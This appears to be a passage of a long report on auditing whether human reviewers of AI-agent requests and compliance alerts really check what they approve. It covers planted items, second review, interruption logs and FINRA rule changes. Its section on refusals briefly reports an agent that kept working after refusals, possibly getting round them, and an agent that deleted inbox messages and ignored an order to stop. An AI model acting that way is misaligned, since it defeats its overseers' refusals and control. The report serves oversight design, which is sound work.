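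The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third had really become less careful. They also warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. If a tool turns someone's twentieth tired click into a standing permission, she may never have decided to allow the actions it takes afterwards.

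Yu and colleagues recommend flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer for a second look. The length of run that triggers a flag should depend on the share of bad requests in the queue. If 1 per cent are bad, the attentive reviewer will fairly often approve 100 in a row, so 300 would be a fairer threshold.

### A blind second review

Planted items test whether a reviewer catches problems the firm has thought of. To find out which real problems she misses, the firm needs to have a second person review a random sample of her decisions, which Velocity Clearing never did. A second reader of even a few of Great Point Capital's 130 "compliant" emails might have noticed the false job title.

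The reviewing department shouldn't choose the sample. The second reviewer should work from the original records without seeing the first reviewer's name, comment or decision, because reading "closed, no issues" makes her more likely to agree. Mixing in some escalated alerts prevents her from guessing that every alert was closed. When the two reviewers disagree, a third person can decide, again without knowing which reviewer reached which decision.

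Suppose the brokerage re-reviews 200 of the 1,700 alerts its analysts closed in March. At twenty minutes each, this takes about 67 hours. The second review finds that six alerts, or 3 per cent, should have been escalated, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 6 per cent. That rate suggests about 51 wrongly closed alerts for the whole month, and plausibly from 20 to 110.

If the firm also re-examines the 40 alerts the analysts escalated and finds that 30 were rightly escalated, it can estimate the share of bad alerts the analysts caught. About 81 alerts needed escalating (30 plus 51), and the analysts caught 30 of them, or 37 per cent. Because of sampling uncertainty, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths. The analysts closed 97.7 per cent of the alerts they handled, almost the same as the attentive reviewer's approval rate, but they caught less than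 half as many of the bad ones as she would.

This method works poorly when bad items are very rare. If 1 closed alert in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 200 will contain no errors about 82 per cent of the time. Planted items are more useful in such cases, as are samples from high-risk customers or from a reviewer's fastest decisions, provided the firm reports those results separately from the random sample.

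A second reviewer can share the first one's blind spots. At Cigna, a second doctor upheld a denial that an independent reviewer later overturned. Becker and colleagues report that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether having two people search every item reduces the low-prevalence effect. But double screening may work at least as well as planting items. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (planted items) did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

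### Refusals that held

A reviewer may recognise every bad item and still approve them all because she has learned that refusing achieves nothing. Her employer's written procedures probably give her authority to refuse, but what happened after earlier refusals is better evidence of whether she would have used it.

One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with the coding agent Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask permission. After the practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative, as agents are designed to do, or had reached the forbidden result by another route.

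An assessor can check what happened after each refusal in the log. Suppose an analyst refuses to let an agent email a customer's file to an outside address, and two minutes later the agent saves the file in a folder that the outsider can open. The log contains a real refusal, but the outsider can still get the file. Anthropic's auto mode has a partial safeguard against this. When the classifier blocks an action, the software tells Claude to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and escalates to the user.

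People can get around refusals too, as the bank officers at CommunityBank of Texas did when they explained away a customer's transactions. The assessor should find out how many of the 40 alerts the brokerage escalated in March a principal reversed, how quickly, and what reasons the principal gave. Some reversals are healthy, because analysts also escalate harmless alerts. But a principal who closes 38 of the 40 on the day they arrive, with no new facts, is teaching her analysts that escalating alerts is pointless.

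The assessor should also ask what happened to the people who refused most often. Appraisals, bonuses and changes of duties may show whether they were penalized for it. Analysts who have left the firm can speak more freely than those who remain. If one analyst was moved off the queue after a dispute, that could be a coincidence. But if three of the four who escalated the most were moved within a few months, and none of the others were, the firm should explain why.

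A firm can test authority directly by letting planted alerts go through the whole review process. It doesn't tell the principal which alerts are planted, and it sees what she does with the ones the analysts escalate. If she sends them back marked "close", the analysts have done their job, and more training for them won't fix the problem.

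## Combining the signals to judge approvals of AI agents

An approval log usually contains several weak signals and no conclusive one, so an assessor has to work out what each adds to the others. The following case is invented, but its numbers are realistic.

A brokerage uses AI agents to maintain customer accounts. Three employees, Hall, Novak and Reyes, review the agents' requests alongside their other work and handle a combined total of about 360 a day. Nine in ten are routine, such as correcting a postal address, and the approval prompt contains everything the reviewer needs. The rest are payments from a customer's account to another bank. For these, the prompt shows the amount and the account number, but the reviewer has to open a "details" panel to see who owns the receiving account.

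For 20 working days, the firm logs every decision and plants fictional payments to people with no connection to the customer. The assessor calculates that opening the panel and reading the essential facts takes at least 15 seconds. The counts below exclude the planted payments, except in the last row.

| 20 working days, invented figures | Hall | Novak | Reyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 2,480 | 3,120 | 1,600 |
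| Payments among them | 248 | 312 | 160 |
| Median time, routine request | 5 s | 6 s | 4 s |
| Median time, payment | 48 s | 7 s | 11 s |
| Payments decided in under 15 s | 15 (6%) | 284 (91%) | 93 (58%) |
| Payments with details opened | 236 (95%) | 12 (4%) | 56 (35%) |
| Refusals, all requests | 37 (1.5%) | 47 (1.5%) | 16 (1.0%) |
| Planted payments refused | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 4 |

Hall is attentive. She takes almost ten times as long over a payment as over a routine request, and nearly always opens the details. Her five seconds on a routine request don't necessarily show carelessness, since the people in Yan's study who reviewed every action averaged about eight seconds each (142 seconds for 18 actions) and still blocked 60 per cent of the ones that went beyond their instructions. She refused 11 of 12 planted payments, which is a strong result, although at 95 per cent confidence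 her true miss rate could still be as high as a third.

Novak's approvals of payments are nominal. His approval rate is 98.5 per cent, the same as Hall's, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish them. But 44 of his 47 refusals were routine requests that the software had marked in red as possible duplicates, and he decided 300 payments without opening the details. The log could be faulty, or he could be in the habit of looking up account owners in another system. In either case he would have known who owned the accounts in the planted payments, yet he approved 11 of the 12. An attentive reviewer who misses one bad request in five would do that badly about once in five million attempts. The firm planted only payments, so this verdict doesn't extend to his routine approvals.

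The evidence on Reyes is inconclusive. She decided more than half of her payments in under 15 seconds and didn't open most of the details. She says she looks up the account owner in the payments system, on a second monitor, before she opens the prompt. That would explain both figures, but the payments system doesn't log searches, so there is no record to confirm it. She also works evenings, when the firm planted only four bad payments, and she caught three. An attentive reviewer would catch exactly three of four about 41 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who catches only half of all bad requests would do so 25 per cent of the time. Those probabilities are too close to show which kind of reviewer she is.

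Twelve more planted payments would probably be enough to tell the two kinds of reviewer apart. The attentive reviewer would catch at least eight of them 93 per cent of the time, while someone who catches three bad requests in ten would catch that many about 1 per cent of the time.

The assessor could also ask Reyes, a few minutes after an approval, whose account the money went to and why. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a much larger version of this for AI companies. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and spends perhaps ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers, and they get too little notice to learn what they should have known when they accepted it. If they can't explain an important part, any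 release that depends on the work stops until they can.

These audits can cover just a sample. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Questions about a single approval have to come soon after it, because Reyes decides 80 requests a day and can't be expected to remember one from last week.

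### Ranking the signals

The table below ranks the signals by how well they separate real from nominal approval. The order is a judgement, because the studies behind it mostly tested these signals one at a time.

| Signal | How well it separates real from nominal | How easily a reviewer can fake it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted items | Very well, after a dozen or so | Hard, unless the items are recognisable | High: someone has to write and intercept them |
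| Unaided explanation of a recent approval | Well | Hard at short notice | High: it takes an expert's time |
| Corrections and interruptions with a specific reason | Well when there are some; their absence means little | Fairly hard, because the reason has to fit the work | Low: the agent's log usually has them |
| Blind second review | Fairly well; it measures missed errors, not attention | Hard | High |
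| Details opened | Well for rejecting an approval, poorly for confirming one | Easy: click and close | Low |
| Review time against a minimum | Well for rejecting, poorly for confirming | Easy: wait | Low |
| Written comments | Poorly, especially if an agent drafts them | Very easy | Low |
| Approval rate | Hardly at all without the share of bad requests | Easy: refuse a few harmless requests | Almost none |

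The signals that are easiest to collect are mostly also easy to fake. A sensible firm would log whether reviewers opened the details of each request and how long they took, then use those records to decide where to place planted items and assign its experts.

Two signals strengthen each other when an innocent explanation for one would not also explain the other. A second monitor would explain both Reyes's short times and her unopened details, so seeing both is little better than seeing one. Suppose very short payment reviews are six times as common among nominal reviewers as among attentive ones, and so are unopened details. Opening the details takes time, so nearly every review under 15 seconds also leaves them unopened. An assessor who has already counted the short time therefore learns little from the unopened details. Together, the two signals multiply the odds that the reviewer was nominal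 by a number much nearer six than the 36 that would be right if they were independent.

Planted items and the log of opened details make a much better pair. A reviewer who misses a planted payment with the details closed never looked at them, but if she misses it with the details open, the problem may be her training or a confusing panel. A correction is stronger evidence alongside a display record, because a reviewer who objects to a name that appeared only in the details panel must have read it there. A second review also complements planted items, since it covers mistakes that nobody at the firm thought to plant.

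Other pairs of signals are redundant. The approval rate and the number of refusals give the same information. If the agent drafts a comment and the reviewer saves it unchanged, the comment adds no evidence beyond the click that accepted it.

### Supervision that leaves no approval

Some people supervise an agent by watching it work, stopping it when something looks wrong, or checking the result, rather than by approving each action. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners move between setting limits in advance, monitoring, and reviewing afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have. More and more records will come from this kind of supervision. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, its automated replacement for approval prompts, would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans, not just in its coding agent.

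The study of experienced users that Resilient Cyber summarised is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) So at least some of the people who had stopped approving actions were probably still watching.

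Interruptions are better evidence here because a person who makes no effort doesn't produce them. The easiest response to an approval prompt is to click "allow", which creates a sign-off. When nobody has to approve anything, the easiest response is to do nothing, which leaves no entry. An interruption, a correction or a rollback (undoing what the agent did) is logged only if somebody acts, and it often comes with a reason that an assessor can check. Suppose an agent is preparing 60 refunds, and a supervisor stops it after the twelfth and writes, "You're using last year's fees." The supervisor could hardly have written that without looking at the work, and the assessor can find out whether it was true and whether the agent corrected the first twelve.

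A count of interruptions alone is a much weaker signal. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already got enough help. If those shares hold for experienced users, these users corrected the agent or gave it missing context in only about 3 turns in 100. Bodkin and colleagues add that an intervention rate can't distinguish people who understand the code from people who react when the output looks wrong or something fails.

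The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same figures more sceptically. It says that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve more partly because the software asks them to by default. Users who disliked the tool may have left long before their 750th session.

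How often supervisors intervene also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So a session with no interventions may mean that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody was watching. A firm can find out which by planting a harmless fault in the agent's work and timing how long the supervisor takes to stop the agent.

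A log of interruptions can't replace prior approval for irreversible actions, because an interruption may come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and ignored her order to stop. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

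Rules set in advance can also be real supervision if they settle whether an agent may act. Yan had 35 participants write four rules each, covering spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the agent could act always, never or only after asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent later asked, they approved 67 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to approve every action individually. The comparison leaves out actions that a rule had already settled. An assessor should therefore count only the rules that allow or forbid something outright.

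### What a steady revert rate leaves open

Outcomes look like the obvious way to settle the matter. If the approved work turns out well, surely the reviewers did their job.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, fell slightly.

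But human review declined over the same period. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave twice as many silent approvals. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests. The revert rate did not move as human review declined, which suggests that it is not a good measure of human review.

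A revert happens only when somebody notices a mistake and decides to undo the change. Roughly,

revert share = share of changes that are bad × share of bad changes that somebody notices and reverts

The revert share is 1.2 per cent if 2 per cent of changes are bad and staff revert 60 per cent of those, but also if 3 per cent are bad and staff revert only 40 per cent. Both figures could plausibly change this way when fewer people read the code. The share also doesn't show growth in the number of reverts, and He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level.

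They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes afterwards. Within a week of submitting an AI-written change, developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after submitting other changes. But they also opened a new feature there 4.8 points more often, so they were probably just busier. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They add that the measures miss security incidents, code that becomes hard to maintain and undiscovered defects.

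Quality may really have held up, because the AI wrote good code or because the automated reviewers caught the mistakes. In either case, a person who approved everything without reading it would have a good record.

Anthropic has published outcome figures that favour automated checks. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The harm was graded by a model, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode and tasks. Even if the comparison between modes is fair, it can't show which users read their prompts.

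A single bad outcome is equally weak evidence against a reviewer. Hall missed one planted payment in twelve. If that payment had been real, a customer would have lost money despite an attentive review. An assessor should use a bad outcome to choose which approval to examine, then judge that approval by what the reviewer saw and did at the time.

### Objections to measuring reviewers

Managers who learn that long reviews look good may demand long reviews. He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also offer a useful test, which is to work out what cheating would look like and search for it. Developers could have met the company's target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They could have worked longer hours, but extra working days explained at most a fifth of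 the gain. So the target probably produced more code, but it didn't cover review.

The same approach works for approvals. If reviewers are waiting longer just to look careful, their times will stop varying with the length of the request. If they are opening details for show, many panels will close within a second. Planted items are the hardest signal to game because the main way to score well is to catch bad requests. A reviewer could refuse nearly everything, but her refusals of harmless requests would show what she was doing.

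Timing staff closely is also intrusive, and the law may restrict it. Amazon's French warehouses used an indicator that flagged employees who scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing them. *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the EU's data protection board, reports that France's data protection regulator treated it as one of three illegal indicators and fined the company €32 million. PPC Land reports that France's highest administrative court disagreed in December 2025, accepting the indicator because it was meant to find handling errors and did not make employees work at a particular speed.

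The court still fined Amazon €15 million, mainly for how long it kept the data. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national court rulings, the company stored all its indicators for 31 days, for various purposes, without distinguishing between them, and had not shown why it needed each one for that long. Amazon also didn't contest a finding that it had failed to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policies.

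This French ruling concerns warehouse work, and employment law elsewhere may be stricter or looser. Still, it suggests how a firm could measure approval times in a way it could defend. A flag for payments approved too fast to have been read resembles the indicator the court accepted, while ranking reviewers by speed would be much harder to justify. The firm should tell reviewers what it logs, even though they may then change their behaviour. It could keep review times for payments as evidence of supervision, stating why it keeps them for that long, and reduce times for routine requests to monthly totals after a few days. Deleting all review times quickly would protect staff from monitoring but leave attentive reviewers with no evidence in their favour.

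Managers also risk accusing or punishing the wrong people. Suppose a company has 200 reviewers, of whom 10 approve without reading. A flag based on review times picks out 9 of those 10, but also a tenth of the 190 attentive reviewers. About two-thirds of the people flagged (19 of 28) would be attentive reviewers.

A statistical flag should therefore start an inquiry. Bodkin and colleagues propose using automated measures to choose which work to audit, and they say a failed audit should not lead to discipline or a worse performance review. That may be too lenient on someone who knowingly signs for checks she never made, but it makes sense in most cases, because people who expect punishment will hide what they don't understand. The assessor should show the reviewer the flagged approvals and ask how she made them before deciding what they mean. If the brokerage had disciplined Reyes for her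 review times alone, it might never have heard about the second monitor.

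## Repairing a review process that has become nominal

A firm that finds empty sign-offs should stop relying on them before it decides how to fix the queue. In the invented case of the three reviewers, someone else has to take over Novak's payments at once. At Hall's usual 48 seconds each, they would have added about twelve minutes a day to her work over the 20 days. The firm can manage that while it finds out what went wrong.

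The old entries should stay as they are, even if they are embarrassing. Mutual Service Corporation turned a staffing problem into a falsification case by putting old dates on late reviews. A new review should have its own date and reviewer's name, with a link to the entry it replaces. A firm should also suspend routine deletion of access logs and correct what it has told any auditor or examiner who received the sign-offs as proof of supervision.

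### Looking back

A look-back review re-examines past decisions after a firm learns that the original reviews were unreliable. It can cover all of Novak's payments. If he has done the job for a year, he has decided about 3,900 payments, and checking them all at Hall's pace would take 52 hours. The checker should start with the most recent payments, because the receiving bank may still hold the money.

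Surveillance alerts take longer. The brokerage closes about 1,700 a month, so reviewing a year's closures at twenty minutes each would take 6,800 hours. Instead, it can review a sample of 60 from each month, which takes 240 hours, and use the results to find out when the reviews went bad. If the samples from January to June contain at most one wrong closure each, and those from July onwards contain six to nine each, the firm has good reason to reopen everything from July. It should take a larger sample from June before deciding to leave that month's closures alone, because one error in 60 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 8 per cent.

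Reopening the 10,200 alerts from July to December would still take 3,400 hours, or about 20 months of one analyst's time. The firm can begin with high-risk customers and examine all of a customer's alerts together, which avoids repeated searches and reveals patterns that are not visible in single alerts. It should base the start date on the samples, or on an event such as a departure or a change of software, because a date chosen to fit the budget is harder to defend.

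The original reviewers and their manager shouldn't run the look-back, since they would be judging their own work. Outsiders, though, may know little about the business and have a deadline to meet. Coinbase, for example, had to have its contractors' closures checked again. A look-back therefore needs its own planted items and second review, at least for the people who work fastest.

Regulators often write this work into a settlement order. Velocity Clearing, for example, had to hire an independent consultant. Such orders typically set a deadline for hiring a consultant acceptable to the regulator and bar the firm from dismissing the consultant without permission. The consultant examines the procedures and sometimes past transactions, then reports to both the firm and the regulator. The firm must adopt the recommendations by a second deadline or propose something equally good. Lighter orders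 require only that a senior officer certify in writing, within a few months, that the firm has fixed the problem.

That certificate is also a sign-off, and an officer can sign it without examining anything, just as an analyst can close an alert without reviewing it. An assessor should ask what the officer examined. The results of 60 planted items are much better supporting evidence than a new procedures manual.

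### Alert caps at Wachovia and U.S. Bank

Once the firm knows how much was missed, it needs less to review, more reviewers, or both. The quickest fix is to make the software raise fewer alerts, but two large American banks did this badly. Wachovia tuned its monitoring system to keep alerts near 300 a month. According to FinCEN, U.S. Bank improperly capped the number of alerts its software generated and employed too few people to review them.

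Capping alerts at 300 makes the records look better. Every alert gets reviewed, the backlog disappears, and analysts have time to write careful notes. These sign-offs may all reflect real supervision of the remaining alerts, but no one sees the suspicious transactions that would have raised alerts beyond the cap.

An assessor can check the monthly totals for signs that alerts were capped. If alerts arose independently at an average of 300 a month, chance alone would usually move the total up or down by about 17, and changes in customers' business would move it further. A year of totals between 295 and 305 would suggest that someone had set the number. The assessor should then ask for the document that justified the threshold. If it covers headcount but not which transactions are risky, the bank chose the threshold to suit its staffing.

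Raising a threshold can still be right, since most alerts are false, but the firm has to sample cases below the threshold to find out what it would miss. Suppose the software scores each pattern of trading and raises an alert at 80. Analysts fully investigate 200 cases that scored between 70 and 79, mixed with ordinary alerts so that nobody knows which are which. If 12 of the 200 deserve escalation, the rate is 6 per cent, compared with the nearly 5 per cent that the second review suggested for the alerts the software raised. The threshold of 80 is then not usefully separating cases that deserve escalation from those that don't. If 3,000 cases a month score between 70 and 79, the firm would be missing about 180 that deserve escalation.

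If none of the 200 deserves escalation, the true share could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 45 cases a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those cases might be. A principal should make and sign that decision, and repeat the test whenever the customers or the software change.

No firm can investigate everything, and managers with a fixed budget may object that every threshold is partly a staffing decision. A firm can still rank its alerts, work down from the most serious and leave the rest in the system marked as unreviewed. Unlike a cap on alerts, this lets everyone see how much work the staff didn't reach, and gives a manager who wants more analysts a number to show the board.

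### Two approvals that FINRA proposed to drop

Some sign-offs are better abolished than repaired. FINRA made two proposals of this kind on July 9, 2026, and the reasons for them differ.

The simpler one concerns investment advisers who buy a block of shares for several customers at once and then tell the brokerage how to divide it. If the instructions arrived after the day of the trade, a principal had to approve them. The rule dates from 2002 and was meant to prevent abuses such as cherry-picking, in which an adviser waits to see how the price moves and gives the profitable trades to favoured accounts.

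In its filing with the SEC, FINRA (2026) argued that this approval does little to catch cherry-picking. The principal is seeing the division of the order for the first time and has nothing to compare it with. The principal also judges each instruction in isolation, but cherry-picking shows up only over many trades. Lateness is a poor warning sign too, because an adviser may be waiting for a customer's consent or opening a new account. The approval also interrupts an automated process that normally has to finish within one business day of the trade.

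Suppose an adviser divides each of 40 late orders between two accounts after the price has risen, and the account of the adviser's brother gets the larger share 32 times. If the split had nothing to do with the price, and each account was equally likely to get the larger share, the brother's account would get it 32 or more times in only about one of every 11,000 sets of 40 orders. Yet a principal who approved the 40 instructions one by one would have seen nothing odd in any of them.

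FINRA estimated that about 1.5 per cent of share allocations, or 3.5 per cent by value, happen after the trade date. These figures include allocations other than bulk adviser orders, so they are only a rough guide. FINRA considered moving the approval to after the allocation, but rejected the idea because firms might have to reverse trades.

The case for abolishing the approval is stronger than the safeguards that remain. Advisers still owe their customers a fiduciary duty, the SEC still examines them, and a brokerage still may not knowingly help an adviser to allocate unfairly. But a brokerage that never looks at the pattern of allocations is unlikely to know that they are unfair. Firms must measure how often allocations are late, and they could use the same data to run the comparison above, but FINRA's change doesn't require them to. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment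 Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) announced in September that the SEC had approved the change, which took effect on November 16, 2026.

The other proposal would no longer require advance approval of all retail communications. FINRA points to volume and to rules that no longer fit, rather than to a lack of information, since the principal can see the whole item. A social media post needs advance approval if it is "static" but not if it is "interactive", and that distinction has become less clear. Under the proposal, a firm could keep approving everything in advance, or it could decide what to approve by weighing eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the material, any performance figures, and the firm's history of problems.

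FINRA expects no material loss of protection for investors, but its evidence for this is thin. The noncompliance rates in its notice cover material that principals had already approved, so they don't measure how many bad drafts the principals stopped. A firm would need to know that before removing the approval. To find out, it can spend three months collecting the drafts that its principals refuse or correct, then sort them by type. If they changed nothing in 2,000 routine event notices but corrected one fund comparison in five, the firm knows to keep the approval for fund comparisons.

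FINRA would keep requiring new firms to file widely distributed material before using it, because most of their first-year filings were noncompliant. It would also start the one-year period for this requirement at a firm's first filing. The year now starts when a firm's membership takes effect, and the average new firm files nothing for its first 111 business days.

Several people who wrote to FINRA supported the change but found gaps in it. Collins points out that keeping a communication is different from reviewing it and that the proposal doesn't explain how FINRA would judge a sampling programme. A firm with thousands of podcasts and posts can't tell whether it must look at each one just to decide how risky it is. Arroyave argues that supervision starts with capturing messages from every platform staff use, since no reviewer, human or AI, can check a message the firm never stored. He also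 thinks FINRA has understated the cost.

In another comment, the International Council for Derivative Trading, which discloses its interest as an issuer of credentials, wants the factor on qualifications to cover the reviewer of record, because AI separates the person who reviews a text from whatever wrote it. This seems right, because if a model drafts an advertisement, the preparer's experience is little evidence of whether anyone competent has checked it.

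A year earlier, in response to a broader FINRA consultation, the state regulators' association warned more generally that firms could do harm by using technology they don't fully understand, vet and test (NASAA, 2025). On the other side, Mannello, who supervises advertising, prefers a risk-based approach over uniform review before use. Targeted News Service reported that the American Securities Association, a trade group, also applauded the proposal.

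Comments on the proposal closed on September 11, 2026. FINRA needs the SEC's approval to change the rule, so firms should keep approving retail communications in advance until a change takes effect. The proposal is separate from the amendment to the same rule that the SEC approved in October. Almazora (2026) explains in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that the amendment lets brokerages show projected performance to suitable investors under certain conditions. It doesn't remove the requirement for a principal's approval.

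### Letting software approve routine requests

A firm can also keep checking every item but have software check the routine ones. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic's auto mode uses a second AI model to screen the agent's actions. In surveillance, an agent could investigate alerts, close those that meet written criteria and pass the rest to an analyst.

Automating the routine requests would save little time at the brokerage with three reviewers. About 324 of its 360 daily requests are routine, and at five seconds each they take 27 minutes. The 36 payments take 29 minutes if everyone works at Hall's pace. The better argument for automation is that reviewers would no longer see nine harmless address changes for every payment, so they would be less likely to get into the habit of approving requests without reading them.

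People would still have to sign some things, and each signature would carry more weight than a click on an address change.

| What a person signs | When | What should make her refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The list of requests the software may decide | Before it starts, and at each change | A type of request that nobody has tested |
| The test results | Before it starts, and for each new version | Too many misses of any one type |
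| Single requests outside the list, such as payments | Before the agent acts | Facts that don't fit the customer's instructions |
| The sample of automatic approvals | Every week or month | Errors above a limit set in advance |

When software approves something without human review, the log should name the software and its version as the approver. If the log names an analyst because she was on duty, the firm has created a new nominal sign-off. The firm may not fully automate some decisions, such as freezing a British customer's account, without the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

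In his comment on FINRA's proposal, Gupta describes how to check the machine reviewer. When a model drafts ten thousand messages, he writes, "reviewing any one of them is theater". He wants firms to use the methods banks use for other important models. Firms would test the system before use against the violations it is supposed to prevent, monitor its live output with limits that trigger escalation, and send high-risk items to a person. People independent of the department that uses the system would challenge the results.

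He is right about reading one message, though a firm could learn a good deal about the ten thousand from a random sample of 300. Software is also far easier to test than a person. A firm can give it 3,000 planted items in an afternoon, and if it catches them all, its miss rate on items of that kind is probably below 0.1 per cent. An analyst who gets 30 planted items a year would take 100 years to provide the same evidence.

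The words "of that kind" matter because software repeats its mistakes. A tired analyst may miss one hidden account and catch the next, but an agent that searches only by surname will miss every account held through a company, and a customer who notices can keep exploiting the gap. The firm should therefore report misses by type and keep adding types, starting with the errors its look-back found. The choice of test items also affects the score. Anthropic's classifier, for example, did better on planted commands than on real cases of agents overstepping their instructions.

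The agent and the model that checks it also need different sources of information. If the checker relies on the agent's summary, it can approve a false account as easily as a person can. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonable system for reviewing communications if firms vet, test and monitor them.

A firm also has to decide in advance when the software loses its authority and who will take over its work. A limit of, say, two misses in 100 planted items is of little use if the firm has dismissed the reviewers who would take over. The firm could keep reviewers in practice by sending them a few per cent of routine requests, which would also supply the weekly sample.

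### Responsibility for the workload

Fixing the queue leaves open who should answer for the period when nobody was really reviewing it. Regulators usually penalise the firm, and for much larger sums than they take from individuals. U.S. Bank's 2018 settlements with FinCEN and other authorities totalled $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's memo *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. In March 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations. That is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of what the bank had to pay, but it fell on a man who had held authority over the programme, while the bank's shareholders ultimately bore the larger sum.

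The case against LaFontaine concerned the cap on alerts, the shortage of staff and what he knew about them. He had not closed suspicious alerts unread. Banking Dive reported that, according to FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, both subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised". Those warnings put him in a very different position from an executive who relied in good faith on a clean backlog report.

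Some compliance professionals objected to the penalty. ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reported a view that it might even be illegal, because only the anti-money-laundering officer and the board are formally accountable for gaps in the programme. If that were the law, a bank could give staffing decisions to an executive with neither title, and nobody could be penalised for them. A better objection is that personal penalties may deter good people from taking compliance jobs, or lead them to avoid receiving warnings in writing. That is a reason to reserve such penalties for people who had both the knowledge and the power to act, and FinCEN based its case against LaFontaine on both.

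Blaming the last reviewer is easier because her name is on the entry, but it can spare whoever set her workload. Punishing one of the overloaded analysts at CommunityBank of Texas for a missed alert would have left her successor with the same queue. In the Mutual Service case, FINRA instead suspended Kaminski, the executive in charge, and only cautioned the borrowed employee who typed the entries.

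But overload doesn't excuse every sign-off. An analyst who marks 400 unread alerts as reviewed gives her manager a false report, and a manager who sees no backlog may believe the team is coping. To decide who is responsible, an assessor can work out whether a careful reviewer could have finished the queue in the hours available. If so, the empty sign-offs are mainly the reviewer's failure. If not, the assessor should check staffing requests, emails and minutes to find out who knew about the overload, and should identify who could have hired people or slowed the intake of work.

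A firm can make that inquiry unnecessary by having the manager who controls the headcount sign a workload statement every quarter. The statement would list the expected number of items, the minutes each type needs, the hours available and the number of items the team won't reach. For March, the brokerage's statement would have shown 2,300 alerts, including the opening backlog, and enough time for 1,008 full investigations. The manager would then have had to provide more staff, justify quicker closures for a defined group of alerts, or acknowledge the shortfall in a signed statement.

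Reviewers also need a third disposition, "not reviewed, out of time". Most systems only let an analyst close or escalate an alert, and if she has 60 left at five o'clock, neither option would be accurate. Managers may dislike the new option because an examiner can count the entries, but it also lets managers count them the same afternoon.
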